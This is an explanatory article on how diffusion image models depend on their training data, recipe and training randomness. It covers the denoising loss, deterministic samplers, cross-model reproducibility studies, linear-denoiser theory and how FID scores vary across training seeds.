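# How diffusion image models depend on their training data, recipe and chance, and what happens when one is retrained

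## How a diffusion model is trained, and what "the same recipe" leaves open

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from images, then makes new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts, is a well-known example. Developers often publish a model with some account of its recipe, meaning everything they chose for the training run: the images and how they were filtered, the captions, the network's architecture, the loss, the noise schedule, the optimiser, the length of training and any tuning afterwards.

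Two teams that follow the same recipe may end up with different models. Published experiments appear to conflict on how much the models will differ, partly because "the same recipe" can mean different things. A training run uses an enormous quantity of random numbers that no recipe lists, and a written recipe may leave out choices that affected the result. Both gaps are easier to see after following a run step by step.

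### From picture to noise and back

A computer stores a picture as a long list of numbers. Noising a clean picture $y$ means adding to each number a random amount from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level. The noisy picture is $x = y + n$, where $n$ is the list of random amounts. A small $\sigma$ gives a grainy photograph. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) uses values of $\sigma$ from 0.002 to 80 on images whose numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.5. At the top of that range, the noisy picture is practically indistinguishable from pure noise.

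The network at the centre of the model is the denoiser, $D_\theta$. It receives $x$ and $\sigma$ and returns an estimate of $y$. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$, the numbers inside the network, so as to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\,y,\,n}\Big[\lambda(\sigma)\,\big\|D_\theta(y+n;\sigma)-y\big\|^2\Big]$$

The double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared differences between the estimate and the true picture at every position in the list. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pictures $y$ from the training data, noise levels $\sigma$ from a distribution that the developer picks, and noise $n$ of that level. The developer also chooses the weight $\lambda(\sigma)$, which sets how much an error at each noise level counts.

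Many different clean pictures could lie under one noisy picture, and the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is their average, each weighted by its probability given the noisy picture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, for networks that predict the noise, recovering the exact noise from one observation is generally impossible, so the best available answer is again a conditional mean. Under heavy noise the best estimate of the picture approaches the average of the whole dataset, and under light noise it is nearly the picture itself. This ideal estimate depends only on the data and the noise level, not on architecture or chance. It matters a good deal whether "the data" means the training images themselves or the wider population behind them. Rescaled as $(D(x;\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$, the estimate becomes the score, which points from the noisy picture towards more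 probable ones.

Developers differ over what the network should output. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, had theirs predict the noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats this as equivalent to predicting the clean picture, because either can be calculated from the other and the noisy picture. Flow-matching models blend the clean picture $y$ with noise $\varepsilon$ of standard deviation 1, for instance as $x_t=(1-t)\,y+t\,\varepsilon$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Their network learns to predict $\varepsilon-y$, the direction in which $x_t$ moves as $t$ increases, again under a squared error. Ma, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *SiT*, show that, for a given way of blending, changing the target is equivalent to changing the weight on each noise level. An ideal network would give the same result whichever target it was trained on,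 but a real one, with finite size and finite training, might not.

A denoiser cannot make a picture from pure noise in one go, because its first estimate is close to the dataset average. The sampler, a short program around the network, therefore works down a list of noise levels $\sigma_0>\sigma_1>\dots>\sigma_N=0$. At each level it computes the current estimate and moves part of the way there:

$$x_{i+1}=x_i+\frac{\sigma_i-\sigma_{i+1}}{\sigma_i}\,\big(D_\theta(x_i;\sigma_i)-x_i\big)$$

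Going from noise level 10 to noise level 8, for example, moves the image a fifth of the way to the estimate. The less noisy image is compatible with fewer clean originals, so the next estimate is sharper. The final step, to noise level zero, moves the image all the way to the last estimate. Karras and colleagues correct each step by averaging the directions at its two ends, and with this correction they needed 35 network evaluations for a 32×32 image.

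A sampler of this type is deterministic. The starting noise is the only source of chance, so the model defines a fixed function from starting noise to finished image, called its noise-to-image map. Researchers can therefore compare two models by giving them the same starting noise and looking at the two images. Stochastic samplers add fresh noise along the way, which corrects some errors from earlier steps, but the comparison then works only if both models also receive identical fresh noise.

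### The parts around the denoiser

Many image models denoise a compressed version of a picture rather than its pixels. A separate network, called a latent autoencoder, compresses the picture into a smaller array and can expand the array back into a picture. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022), a 256×256 colour picture of 196,608 numbers becomes an array of 4,096, and the denoiser works only on that array. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that the denoiser receives alongside the noisy image. Simpler research models have no text encoder and take a class label such as "volcano" instead.

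Classifier-free guidance is a sampling setting that makes images follow the prompt or class more strongly, but usually reduces their variety. During training, the program occasionally blanks out the label, so the network learns to predict both with the label ($p_c$) and without it ($p_\varnothing$). The sampler then uses $p_\varnothing+w\,(p_c-p_\varnothing)$, where $w=1$ gives ordinary sampling and a larger $w$ amplifies the label's effect on the prediction.

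Images are commonly generated with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights from the whole run, rather than with the final weights. Ma and colleagues use a decay of 0.9999, so at each step the average keeps 99.99 per cent of its old value and takes the rest from the current weights. The result mostly reflects roughly the last ten thousand steps. After the main run, many systems are tuned further, by training on a smaller, selected set of images or by adjusting the model towards pictures that people prefer.

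### One run, draw by draw

The loss formula averages over every possible picture and noise pattern. A real training run estimates those averages from random samples, which introduces chance.

The SiT-B model of Ma and colleagues is a convenient example. It has 130 million weights and generates images from class labels. Dufour, Efros and Pérez later trained it many times for *The FID Lottery* (2026). The training set is ImageNet, which holds 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes (*Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP*, 2025). Training lasts 400,000 steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of 256 images, adds noise to them, measures the error in the model's prediction and adjusts the weights slightly.

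| Draw | When | Amount in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | once, before the first step | 130 million weights, apart from layers that start at zero |
| Order of the images | on each pass through the data | about 80 passes |
| Mirror-flipping an image | per training example, with probability ½ | 102.4 million |
| Blanking the label for guidance | per training example, occasionally | 102.4 million |
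| Noise level | per training example | 102.4 million |
| Noise | per training example, 4,096 numbers | about 419 billion |

Training for 400,000 steps with 256 images per step makes 102.4 million training examples, and each needs 4,096 random numbers, one for each value in the compressed picture. The network therefore trains on each photograph about 80 times, with different noise each time, and another run uses the same photographs with a different set of noises. Longer training would not make the two runs cover the same noise, because the program draws new noise at every step. A run of two million steps uses more than two trillion random numbers.

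The recipe sets the distribution from which noise levels are drawn during training, but chance determines which level a particular photograph gets at a given step. According to *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Nichol and Dhariwal, 2021), Ho and his co-authors drew the level uniformly. Karras and colleagues concentrate the draws in the middle of the range because, they argue, very faint noise is both hard to detect and irrelevant, while under very heavy noise the right answer is close to the dataset average.

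Starting weights are also partly fixed and partly random. Peebles and Xie set the final layer to zero and draw most other weights at random, so every copy of the network outputs zero before training, whichever weights were drawn. The copies differ only in their hidden layers, and those differences affect the output once training begins.

All of these draws come from a random number generator, and the training seed is the number that fixes them. A separate sampling seed fixes the starting noise when a finished model makes an image. Two runs with the same training seed can still differ, because computers keep a limited number of digits. The sum of many numbers therefore depends very slightly on the order in which they are added, and that order can vary when several processors combine their results. A tiny difference at one step changes the weights, which changes the next step, and so on for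 the rest of the run.

### Four things "retrain" can mean

Someone who says they retrained a model may have done any of four quite different things.

They may have repeated the identical run, with the same code, data, training seed and type of machine. This tests whether the computation is repeatable. Rounding alone is enough to produce a network with different weights. Dufour and colleagues did the same run 24 times and got weights that typically differed by 5 to 6 per cent of their overall size, though measured quality hardly differed.

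Someone who retrains a model may keep the recipe and change the training seed. The question is then how much of a model's character comes from chance. One extra run will not answer it, because two runs give almost no idea of how much the results vary. Answering it properly takes a lot of computing. Dufour and colleagues used up to 25 runs per condition, and their experiments took about 100,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. Their largest models had 675 million weights, and they regard any statement about production-scale systems as extrapolation.

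When an outsider reconstructs a recipe from a paper, the paper also may not describe everything that mattered. Researchers often take their recipes from earlier papers. Ma and colleagues took their training settings from Peebles and Xie, who took nearly all of theirs from Dhariwal and Nichol's *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), so a reader of the latest paper has to read the other two and probably their code. Even a sampler, which is far simpler than a training run, can give different results when re-implemented. Karras and colleagues re-implemented three published samplers and got consistently better scores than the original programs, partly because those programs contained oversights.

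Finally, a developer may change one part of the recipe to learn what that part does. Ma and colleagues moved from the older design to their own this way, replacing the learning target, the blend of picture and noise, and the sampler in turn. Comparing two single runs mixes the effect of the change with chance differences between the runs, so the comparison's value is limited by how well the developer knows how much results vary from seed to seed. Giving both runs the same seed is only a limited help, because if the change alters the shape of the network, the same random numbers are assigned to different weights.

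Diffusion models can be "reproducible" in one of these senses but not in another, and papers do not always specify which sense applies.

### Specialisation, and what a single score can hide

Users tend to notice specific differences between image models, such as one model handling hands or lettering well, or another defaulting to a glossy look. Specialisation here means a stable difference in which subjects, styles or instructions models handle well, or in what they produce by default.

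Two models have specialised if each draws some subjects better than the other, for example if model A draws better dogs and model B draws better bicycles. If A draws both better, to about the same degree, it is simply the better model. Images from a single model also vary, since it may draw a sound bicycle from one starting noise and a mangled one from the next. To establish a specialisation, an experimenter therefore needs many images per subject from each model, under the same guidance setting. To attribute it to the recipe, they also need several training seeds, since a single run may produce a model that is good at bicycles by chance.

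Most of the literature measures something coarser. The usual yardstick is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium*, introduced for an earlier family of image generators. The evaluator passes a large set of generated images, typically 50,000, and a set of real ones through Inception, an image classifier, and records its internal features for each image. FID compares the two clouds of features by their means and covariances:

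$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m-m_w\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C+C_w-2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance matrix for the generated images, $m_w$ and $C_w$ are those for the real ones, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and zero means the two sets have the same mean and covariance, though they can still differ considerably in other ways.

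FID measures a whole set of images, not individual pictures. With 50,000 images spread over 1,000 classes, each class contributes about 50, so a model could fail completely on one class and only a thousandth of the images would be affected. Strengths and weaknesses can also offset each other, so the dog model and the bicycle model might receive identical scores. Dufour and colleagues point out that differences too small for a person to see can also change the score. They collect earlier criticisms too, including that image resizing and compression can shift FID by as much as the improvement behind a claimed record, and that FID rates diffusion models less favorably than human judges do.

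A model's FID depends on the guidance setting used to generate images as well as on its weights. Ma and colleagues report an FID of 8.3 for their largest model without guidance and 2.06 with a guidance setting of 1.5, both after seven million training steps. Comparing a retrained model with a published one at a different setting will therefore mostly measure the effect of the setting.

Researchers hold three views on what retraining changes. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the data distribution largely determines the outcome, because models of different design trained on the same images turn the same starting noise into nearly the same picture. Dufour and colleagues emphasize chance during training, having found that changing the training seed changes FID more than drawing new samples from one model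 does. The third view is that small choices, such as which images enter the training set, how the captions describe them or how the network processes them, determine what a model can do and what it does by default.

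## First view: the data distribution largely fixes the model

On this view, two training runs on the same images should produce similar models, even though each run uses hundreds of billions of random draws. For a given collection of images, one denoiser has a lower loss than every other, whatever the random draws were. Two runs that both come close to that denoiser must also come close to each other.

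### One best estimate for every noisy picture

The best estimate for a noisy picture $x$ is the weighted average of the clean pictures that could lie under the noise, and a flexible enough network can return a separate estimate for every $x$. Zhang and colleagues write out that average for a training set of $N$ images $y_1,\dots,y_N$. In the notation used so far, it is

$$D^*(x;\sigma)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-y_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

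Training images close to $x$ get large weights, with distance measured relative to the noise level. Under heavy noise all the images get about the same weight, and as the noise becomes light the nearest one gets almost all of it.

Take a training set of two images, each a single pixel, with values +1 and −1. The weight of the first image is $e^{2x/\sigma^2}$ times the weight of the second, and the weighted average simplifies to

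$$D^*(x;\sigma)=\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through the origin. The table shows the previous section's sampler running with this denoiser, starting from a noise value of 5 at noise level 10.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Pixel $x$ | Best estimate $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 2.52 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.26 |
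| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.99 | – |

The pixel ends at 0.99, and more, smaller steps would bring it closer to 1. Starting at −5 gives the mirror image of the table, and the pixel ends at −0.99. The estimate always has the same sign as the pixel, and each step moves the pixel only towards the estimate, so the pixel never crosses zero. In any training run that has reached the optimum, every positive starting noise therefore becomes the image +1 and every negative one becomes −1.

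A generator with the opposite map would turn positive noise into −1 and negative noise into +1. It would still produce half of each image, so the two generators cannot be distinguished by their output alone. A diffusion model near the optimum cannot have this opposite map, because the loss also penalises wrong estimates at all intermediate noise levels. The loss therefore determines which noise becomes which image, as well as the overall mixture of images.

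Two older kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs), lack this property. A GAN learns to turn random numbers into images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A VAE learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them, and makes a new image by decoding a random code. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) point out in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* that rotating the space of random codes does not change the distribution of generated images. Two separately trained GANs therefore need not settle on the same rotation, and the same code can give unrelated images.

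Zhang and colleagues compared two GANs trained on small photographs and two VAEs trained on handwritten digits. Neither pair showed the agreement they found among diffusion models. They take this as a sign that GANs and VAEs do not capture the underlying data distribution. The rotation argument makes that inference doubtful, since even two perfect GANs could differ on every code.

Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so it matters how much a near miss costs. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, prove a bound:

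$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\theta)\;\le\;\int_0^\infty\big(\mathrm{MSE}(D_\theta,\sigma^2)-\mathrm{MSE}(D^*,\sigma^2)\big)\,\sigma^{-3}\,d\sigma$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of images $p_\theta$ is from the true distribution $p$ and is zero when the two are the same. The bracket on the right is the denoiser's mean squared error at one noise level minus the smallest error any denoiser could achieve there. If this excess error is small at every noise level, and very small at low ones, the model generates nearly the right distribution. However, the bound does not guarantee that each starting noise produces the right image. In the one-pixel example, a slightly inaccurate denoiser could turn a starting noise just above zero into the wrong image.

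The argument has a larger gap. The best denoiser in the example produces only +1 and −1, and the general formula likewise reproduces only the training images, so a model that makes new pictures must depart from the formula. Its developers want it to approach the best denoiser for the whole population of images from which the training set came. Nobody can calculate that denoiser, and a finite training set is compatible with many different guesses about the population. The mathematics does not guarantee that independent runs will lead to the same guess, so the rest of the case has to come from experiments.

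### Different models, the same noise

Zhang and colleagues first posted their study in 2023. Most of it uses CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as planes and horses. They gave two trained models the same starting noise and passed the two resulting images to a network built to detect copied pictures, which gives a similarity $s$ with a maximum of 1. Their reproducibility score is the probability that the similarity exceeds 0.6:

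$$\text{reproducibility score}=P\big(s(x_1,x_2)>0.6\big)$$

They estimated this probability from 10,000 starting noises. The threshold is fairly strict, because earlier work had found strong visual resemblance from 0.4 upwards.

Among seven models trained on CIFAR-10, the least similar pair scored about 0.7, meaning that the two models produced matching images from about seven in ten starting noises. A second measure, the share of image pairs whose pixels differ by less than 15 on average on a scale of 0 to 255, was at least 0.68 for every pair of models.

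The seven models differed in several parts of the recipe. Most were U-Nets, which process a picture at several resolutions, mainly using convolutions. A convolution computes each point of its output from a small patch of the input around that point. One model was a transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates every patch to every other. The models also differed in their samplers and in how training added noise. One was trained to imitate an existing diffusion model rather than trained on the images alone.

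In a wider comparison of about twenty models, every pair scored above 0.6, and pairs with similar architectures or a common teacher scored higher than others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences come from errors in the learned weights, which architecture and optimisation influence. So the recipe had some effect on the models even in this study, which makes the strongest claim for convergence.

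Different models also produce similar images from noises near a given starting noise. Zhang and colleagues picked three starting noises that led to pictures of three different classes, and generated images from a 100 by 100 grid of points on the plane through them. They coloured each point according to which of the three original pictures its image most resembled. Three models with different architectures gave maps with very similar regions, so the models had learned much the same borders between one picture and another.

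Two models that receive a class label also produce similar images when given the same noise and the same label. A model without labels produces an image similar to a labelled model's from the same noise, if the label fits the image the unlabelled model produces.

These comparisons vary the recipe. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) instead compared repeated runs of one recipe. To study how generated images can be traced back to training examples, they trained many models independently on CIFAR-10. Pictures generated by different models from the same sampling seed were often impossible to tell apart by eye. The pixel-by-pixel distance between two models' images was far smaller with matching noise than with different noise. Their sampler added fresh noise at every step, and they matched that noise too, which probably makes agreement somewhat easier.

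Georgiev and colleagues repeated the comparison with several released versions of Stable Diffusion, and again the same seed gave noticeably more similar pictures than different seeds did. This is weaker evidence, because later releases continue training from the weights of earlier ones, so they would resemble each other even if independently trained models did not.

Evidence from larger and more varied datasets is also less clear. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold from 0.6 to 0.4, citing the dataset's complexity. They still found agreement between five models, but the scores are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10, and two images that match at 0.4 may differ in more details. The firmest results therefore concern small images from academic datasets, and applying them to a commercial text-to-image system is an extrapolation.

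A copy detector also responds to overall resemblance. Two pictures of a horse in the same pose could pass the test even if one horse has five legs. Models whose images pass this test may still differ in FID from one training seed to the next.

### Agreement by copying and agreement without it

Two models could produce similar images simply because both have memorised the same photographs. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained U-Nets of several sizes on subsets of CIFAR-10 and added a second measurement, the generalisation score. This is the share of generated images that are not close to any training image, using the same 0.6 threshold.

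When the training set was small and the network large, the models agreed with each other and produced copies of their training images. Their noise-to-image maps matched the one calculated from the formula $D^*$, so the argument from the loss holds exactly as stated in this memorisation regime. As the training set grew beyond what the network could copy, agreement fell and then recovered, by which point the models were producing new images. Zhang and colleagues call this second region the generalisation regime. Most practical models operate in it, and the formula for the training images no longer describes what they do.

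They believe that the models in the generalisation regime have all found the best denoiser for the underlying population. Testing this requires a fully known population, so they made two artificial ones. The first was a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions in 48 dimensions, for which they could calculate the ideal score. A trained network's error relative to that ideal fell as the number of training examples rose.

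For the second test, they treated an existing diffusion model as the population. They generated 50,000 images with it and trained a new model of the same architecture on those images alone. The two models had a reproducibility score of 0.80. The new model learned to pair most noises with the same images as the old one, even though the generated images carried no record of which noise had produced them. This is what should happen if the distribution of images determines the map. Zhang and colleagues see a privacy risk, since an outsider might copy the map of a closed commercial system from its public output, although they demonstrated such copying only for a small model.

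Kadkhodaie and colleagues filtered duplicates out of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and trained pairs of U-Nets on subsets with no picture in common, each containing from one to 100,000 images. They had both models in a pair generate an image from the same starting noise, then computed the cosine similarity between the two images. This measure treats each image as a long list of numbers and is 1 when the lists are proportional. They also computed the similarity between each generated image and the closest picture in its own model's training set.

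| Images in each subset | What the two networks produced |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | near copies of their own training images, different for each network |
| 1,000 | pictures similar to a training image, with distortions in places |
| 100,000 | nearly identical new pictures, unlike those in either training set |

As the subsets grew, the two networks' outputs became more similar to each other and less similar to the training pictures. At 100,000 images, each network removed noise from unfamiliar faces just as well as from faces in its own training set. These results are the best evidence that the agreement does not depend on which photographs a model learned from.

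Kadkhodaie and colleagues distinguish agreement between models from accuracy. They define generalisation as low variance, meaning that models trained on different samples come out nearly the same. Such models could all make the same mistake about the population of faces. The good visual quality of the pictures suggests, but does not prove, that any such mistake is not large. Both networks in each pair were also U-Nets of the same design, so the experiment does not show whether the faces or the U-Net were mainly responsible for the common result.

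Earlier training can affect a model when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and then adjusted only some of its layers on subsets of CIFAR-10. With small subsets, the network copied less and agreed less with a model trained from scratch on the same pictures. With large subsets, the earlier training made little difference to either. A large training set seems to override the starting point, at least in a model of this size.

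### How much follows from the mean and covariance

Wang and colleagues offer a surprisingly simple explanation for much of this agreement. Suppose that the denoiser could only be linear, so that its estimate had to be a weighted sum of the noisy pixels plus a constant. The best denoiser of this kind is

$$D(x;\sigma)=\mu+\Sigma\,(\Sigma+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average picture, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together across the dataset. Nothing else about the data enters the formula.

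The covariance matrix is easier to interpret when split into principal components, which are patterns of joint variation ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. In photographs, the components with the most variance tend to be broad patterns of light and dark, and those with the least are fine detail. Along a component with variance $\lambda$, the linear denoiser keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$ of the noisy picture's deviation from the average and discards the rest as noise.

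When the sampler runs with this denoiser from noise level $\sigma_T$, the finished picture's deviation from the average along each component is the starting noise's deviation multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma_T^2)}$. Two datasets with the same average picture and the same covariance would therefore give identical images from identical noise, even if they differed in other ways. Two large random samples from one collection of photographs have almost the same average picture and covariance.

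To test how far this explains real models, Wang and colleagues split FFHQ, a dataset of face photographs, into two sets of 30,000 images, reduced to 32×32 pixels. They trained a U-Net and a transformer on each set and generated pictures from 512 starting noises. The four networks' pictures were closer to each other than to the nearest training photographs, and they resembled the linear formula's predictions. The formula gave almost the same picture whichever set supplied the mean and covariance.

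The formula's pictures only partly resemble the networks'. At 64×64 pixels, the formula's faces look worse, especially around edges. Across starting noises, the networks' pictures matched each other better when they were closer to the formula's, but the correlation was weak, at 0.24, and accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in how well they matched.

Wang and colleagues explain why a deep network should follow a linear formula. At high noise levels, the noise hides everything except the broadest features, so the linear estimate is often accurate. The sampler also fixes the picture's broad layout at these levels, so networks that treat detail differently can begin from nearly the same layout.

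A real training set gives only an approximate covariance matrix, and the main part of the theory works out what that does to the denoiser. Averaged over possible training sets of $n$ images, the linear denoiser behaves as if the noise variance were $\kappa$ instead of $\sigma^2$, where $\kappa$ solves

$$\kappa=\sigma^2+\frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa}$$

and the sum runs over all the components. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is roughly the number of components whose variance exceeds $\kappa$. The more such components there are for each training image, the larger the correction. Limited data thus act like extra noise. The denoiser keeps only $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$ of the deviation along each component, which removes too much fine detail and draws pictures towards the average. Wang and colleagues saw this in deep networks trained on 3,000 faces, which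 produced smooth textures and faces resembling the average one.

The same theory predicts where two denoisers trained on different samples will disagree. For a given noisy picture and noise level, the variance between them along a component is proportional to $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)^2$. With $\kappa=1$ it works out as follows:

| Variance of the component, $\lambda$ | Fraction of the deviation kept, $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$ | Relative disagreement, $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)^2$ |
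|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0098 |

Disagreement is about 25 times larger in the middle row than in the other two. Both denoisers discard the input along a component as noise when the pictures vary very little there, and keep nearly all of it when the pictures vary a great deal. The outcome depends on the exact variance that each training set happened to have only when the signal and the effective noise are about equally strong. Because $\kappa$ falls as the sampler removes noise, the disagreement moves during sampling from the overall shape of a face to small highlights.

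These figures describe single estimates. The pattern is different in finished pictures, where the absolute disagreement between two models is largest along the broad, high-variance components. As the training set grows, the disagreement shrinks first along those components, and the models need many more images before they agree on fine detail.

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on deep networks with training sets of 300 to 30,000 images from several datasets. Using only the covariance of the data and the size of the training set, the theory partly predicted which starting noises would lead to the most disagreement. For U-Nets trained on 30,000 faces, the rank correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.33 over 1,000 starting noises. The actual disagreements were much larger than predicted, which Wang and colleagues attribute to nonlinear differences between the networks.

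They also tried to break the agreement. They scored each face along the second principal component and formed training sets of 3,000 from the bottom, middle and top scores. Another set combined faces from both ends, which increases the variance but leaves the average roughly in the centre. Models trained on these different sets drew clearly different pictures from the same noise, especially when one was trained on the top set and the other on the bottom set. Models trained on two random sets of the same size agreed more closely. The result held for both a U-Net and a transformer, and for a U-Net trained on sets of 10,000.

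This is more direct evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters changed the data and the agreement fell. It suggests that close agreement requires similar means and covariances. But sorting faces by one component also changes whatever tends to vary with it, perhaps the background or the lighting, so the test does not completely isolate the mean and covariance. It also does not show that matching them would be enough if two datasets differed in other ways.

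The length of training also matters. When Wang and colleagues extended training on separate sets of faces from 50,000 steps to 250,000, the networks' pictures first approached the linear prediction and later drifted away from it. As this happened, models trained on different sets also produced less similar pictures. The drift began earlier and went further with small training sets, while with large ones the pictures stayed fairly close to the prediction for around 100,000 steps.

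This counts against the idea that every run is heading for one common optimum. Each model's loss is computed on its own training images, so two training sets with no image in common have different optima. If the models were all approaching the best denoiser for the whole population, more training should bring them closer together. They seem to learn the features their training sets share first, and the peculiarities of their own set later, so some of the agreement in these experiments depends on stopping training early enough.

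### What the network contributes

Linear denoisers agree with each other even more closely than deep networks do, but they produce worse images. A deep network must use more than the data's mean and covariance, and it must infer what a finite dataset does not specify. Kadkhodaie and colleagues think networks converge because their architecture and training favour certain solutions, which happen to suit photographs.

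Their analysis looks at how a denoiser's output responds to small changes in its input. For a network without constant terms, the estimate for a noisy picture $x$ can be written as

$$D(x)=\sum_k \lambda_k(x)\,\langle x,e_k(x)\rangle\,e_k(x)$$

Here each $e_k(x)$ is a pattern of pixels, the angle brackets measure how much of that pattern the noisy picture contains, and $\lambda_k(x)$ is the fraction that the denoiser keeps. (Above, $\lambda_k$ was a variance.) This resembles the linear denoiser, except that the patterns now change with the picture. In trained networks, they are waves that follow the contours of objects and fill the smooth areas between them. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call a set of such patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. A denoiser that adapts to contours can remove noise on either side of an edge without blurring the edge, which the linear formula cannot do.

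The patterns could be a property of photographs that any good denoiser would discover. To test this, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained networks on artificial images for which wave patterns are not the best choice. The networks found most of the right solution but still used some wave patterns that made their denoising worse. Because this preference persisted even when it did harm, it must come from the network or its training rather than the data. On other artificial images, made of smooth regions with smooth borders, such patterns are known to be nearly ideal, and the networks performed close to the theoretical optimum.

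A different account starts from the fact that a convolution processes only a small patch at a time. Wang and colleagues summarise one such theory, published by Kamb and Ganguli in 2024. The best denoiser for the training images copies them because it compares the whole noisy picture with whole training images. A simple convolutional network cannot make that comparison, because it processes only patches and applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. It can match each patch to a patch from a different training image, producing a mosaic that is familiar in every small area but new as a whole. On this account, the network's limitations both prevent copying and determine what the new pictures look like. The theory fits less well where distant parts of a picture must be consistent with one another. In such cases, purely convolutional models sometimes fail to produce a coherent image, and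 models with attention layers, which relate distant regions to each other, do better.

Lukoianov, Yuan, Solomon and Sitzmann took the opposite position in their 2025 reply, *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*. The linear denoiser shows how locality could come from the data. Its formula contains no preference for neighbouring pixels, but it takes its weights from the correlations between pixels, which in photographs are strong between neighbours and much weaker at a distance. A linear denoiser fitted to photographs will therefore rely mostly on nearby pixels under light noise.

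A U-Net and a transformer should fill the gaps in the same dataset differently if the bias towards local patches comes from convolutions, but in much the same way if it comes from the photographs. Their agreement on CIFAR-10 and on faces favours the second explanation but does not settle the matter. Practical U-Nets often contain attention layers too, so these comparisons do not set a purely local network against a global one. The artificial images of Kadkhodaie and colleagues also show that networks have some biases of their own. The photographs and the networks' biases probably both contribute to the agreement, but on ordinary photographs their effects are similar and therefore hard to separate.

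Zhang and colleagues also tested inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part of a picture. They used models already trained on CIFAR-10 and a sampler that steers each step so that the result fits the visible part. Agreement remained high among U-Nets and among transformers, but fell markedly between the two types.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but test neither. The first is that the steering uses the denoiser's slope, which is how much its estimate changes when the noisy picture changes slightly, and two functions can have similar values but different slopes. The second is that the steering may produce noisy pictures unlike those in training. In either case, the models would differ in something that the training loss does not directly measure, where the architecture has more influence on the result.

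## Second view: chance during training changes the result

Two models can turn the same noise into nearly the same picture and still differ in quality. To measure how much of that difference comes from chance, Dufour and colleagues trained several hundred SiT networks on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, repeating each recipe with many training seeds.

On this view, a published model is one of many that its recipe could have produced, and its score depends partly on chance.

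### Twenty-five networks from one recipe

In the central experiment, Dufour and colleagues trained 25 SiT-B networks for 400,000 steps, each with its own training seed. They generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each network, using a different sampling seed for each set and no guidance. This gave 250 FID scores.

The standard deviation of the ten scores from each network averaged 0.137. The 25 networks' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.438, 3.2 times as large. The mean of all 250 scores was 34.74, so the coefficient of variation was about 1.3 per cent between networks and 0.4 per cent between samples from one network. The scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69.

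Training accounts for about nine-tenths of the variance (the squared standard deviation) in a single FID score here, and sampling accounts for the rest. When researchers report an error bar, they often get it by generating several sets of images from one network, which captures only the sampling variance. Averaging the scores of ten sets reduces the sampling deviation from 0.137 to about 0.043, but doesn't show what score a second training run would have produced.

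The networks' average scores ranged from 33.75 to 35.42. That is about how far 25 draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.438 would typically spread, so the worst runs were not failures. A team that trained only one network could have gotten any score in this range without noticing anything unusual.

### Which random draws matter

A training seed fixes three kinds of random draw. To separate their effects, Dufour and colleagues varied one kind at a time and held the other two constant, training 24 or 25 networks for each condition. They also ran a control in which the seed fixed everything, so that only rounding differences between processors remained.

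| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID | Share of the full spread |
|---|---|---|
| All random draws | 0.438 | 100% |
| Noise added to the training images | 0.336 | 77% |
| Starting weights | 0.294 | 67% |
| Order of the images | 0.221 | 51% |
| Rounding only | 0.047 | 11% |

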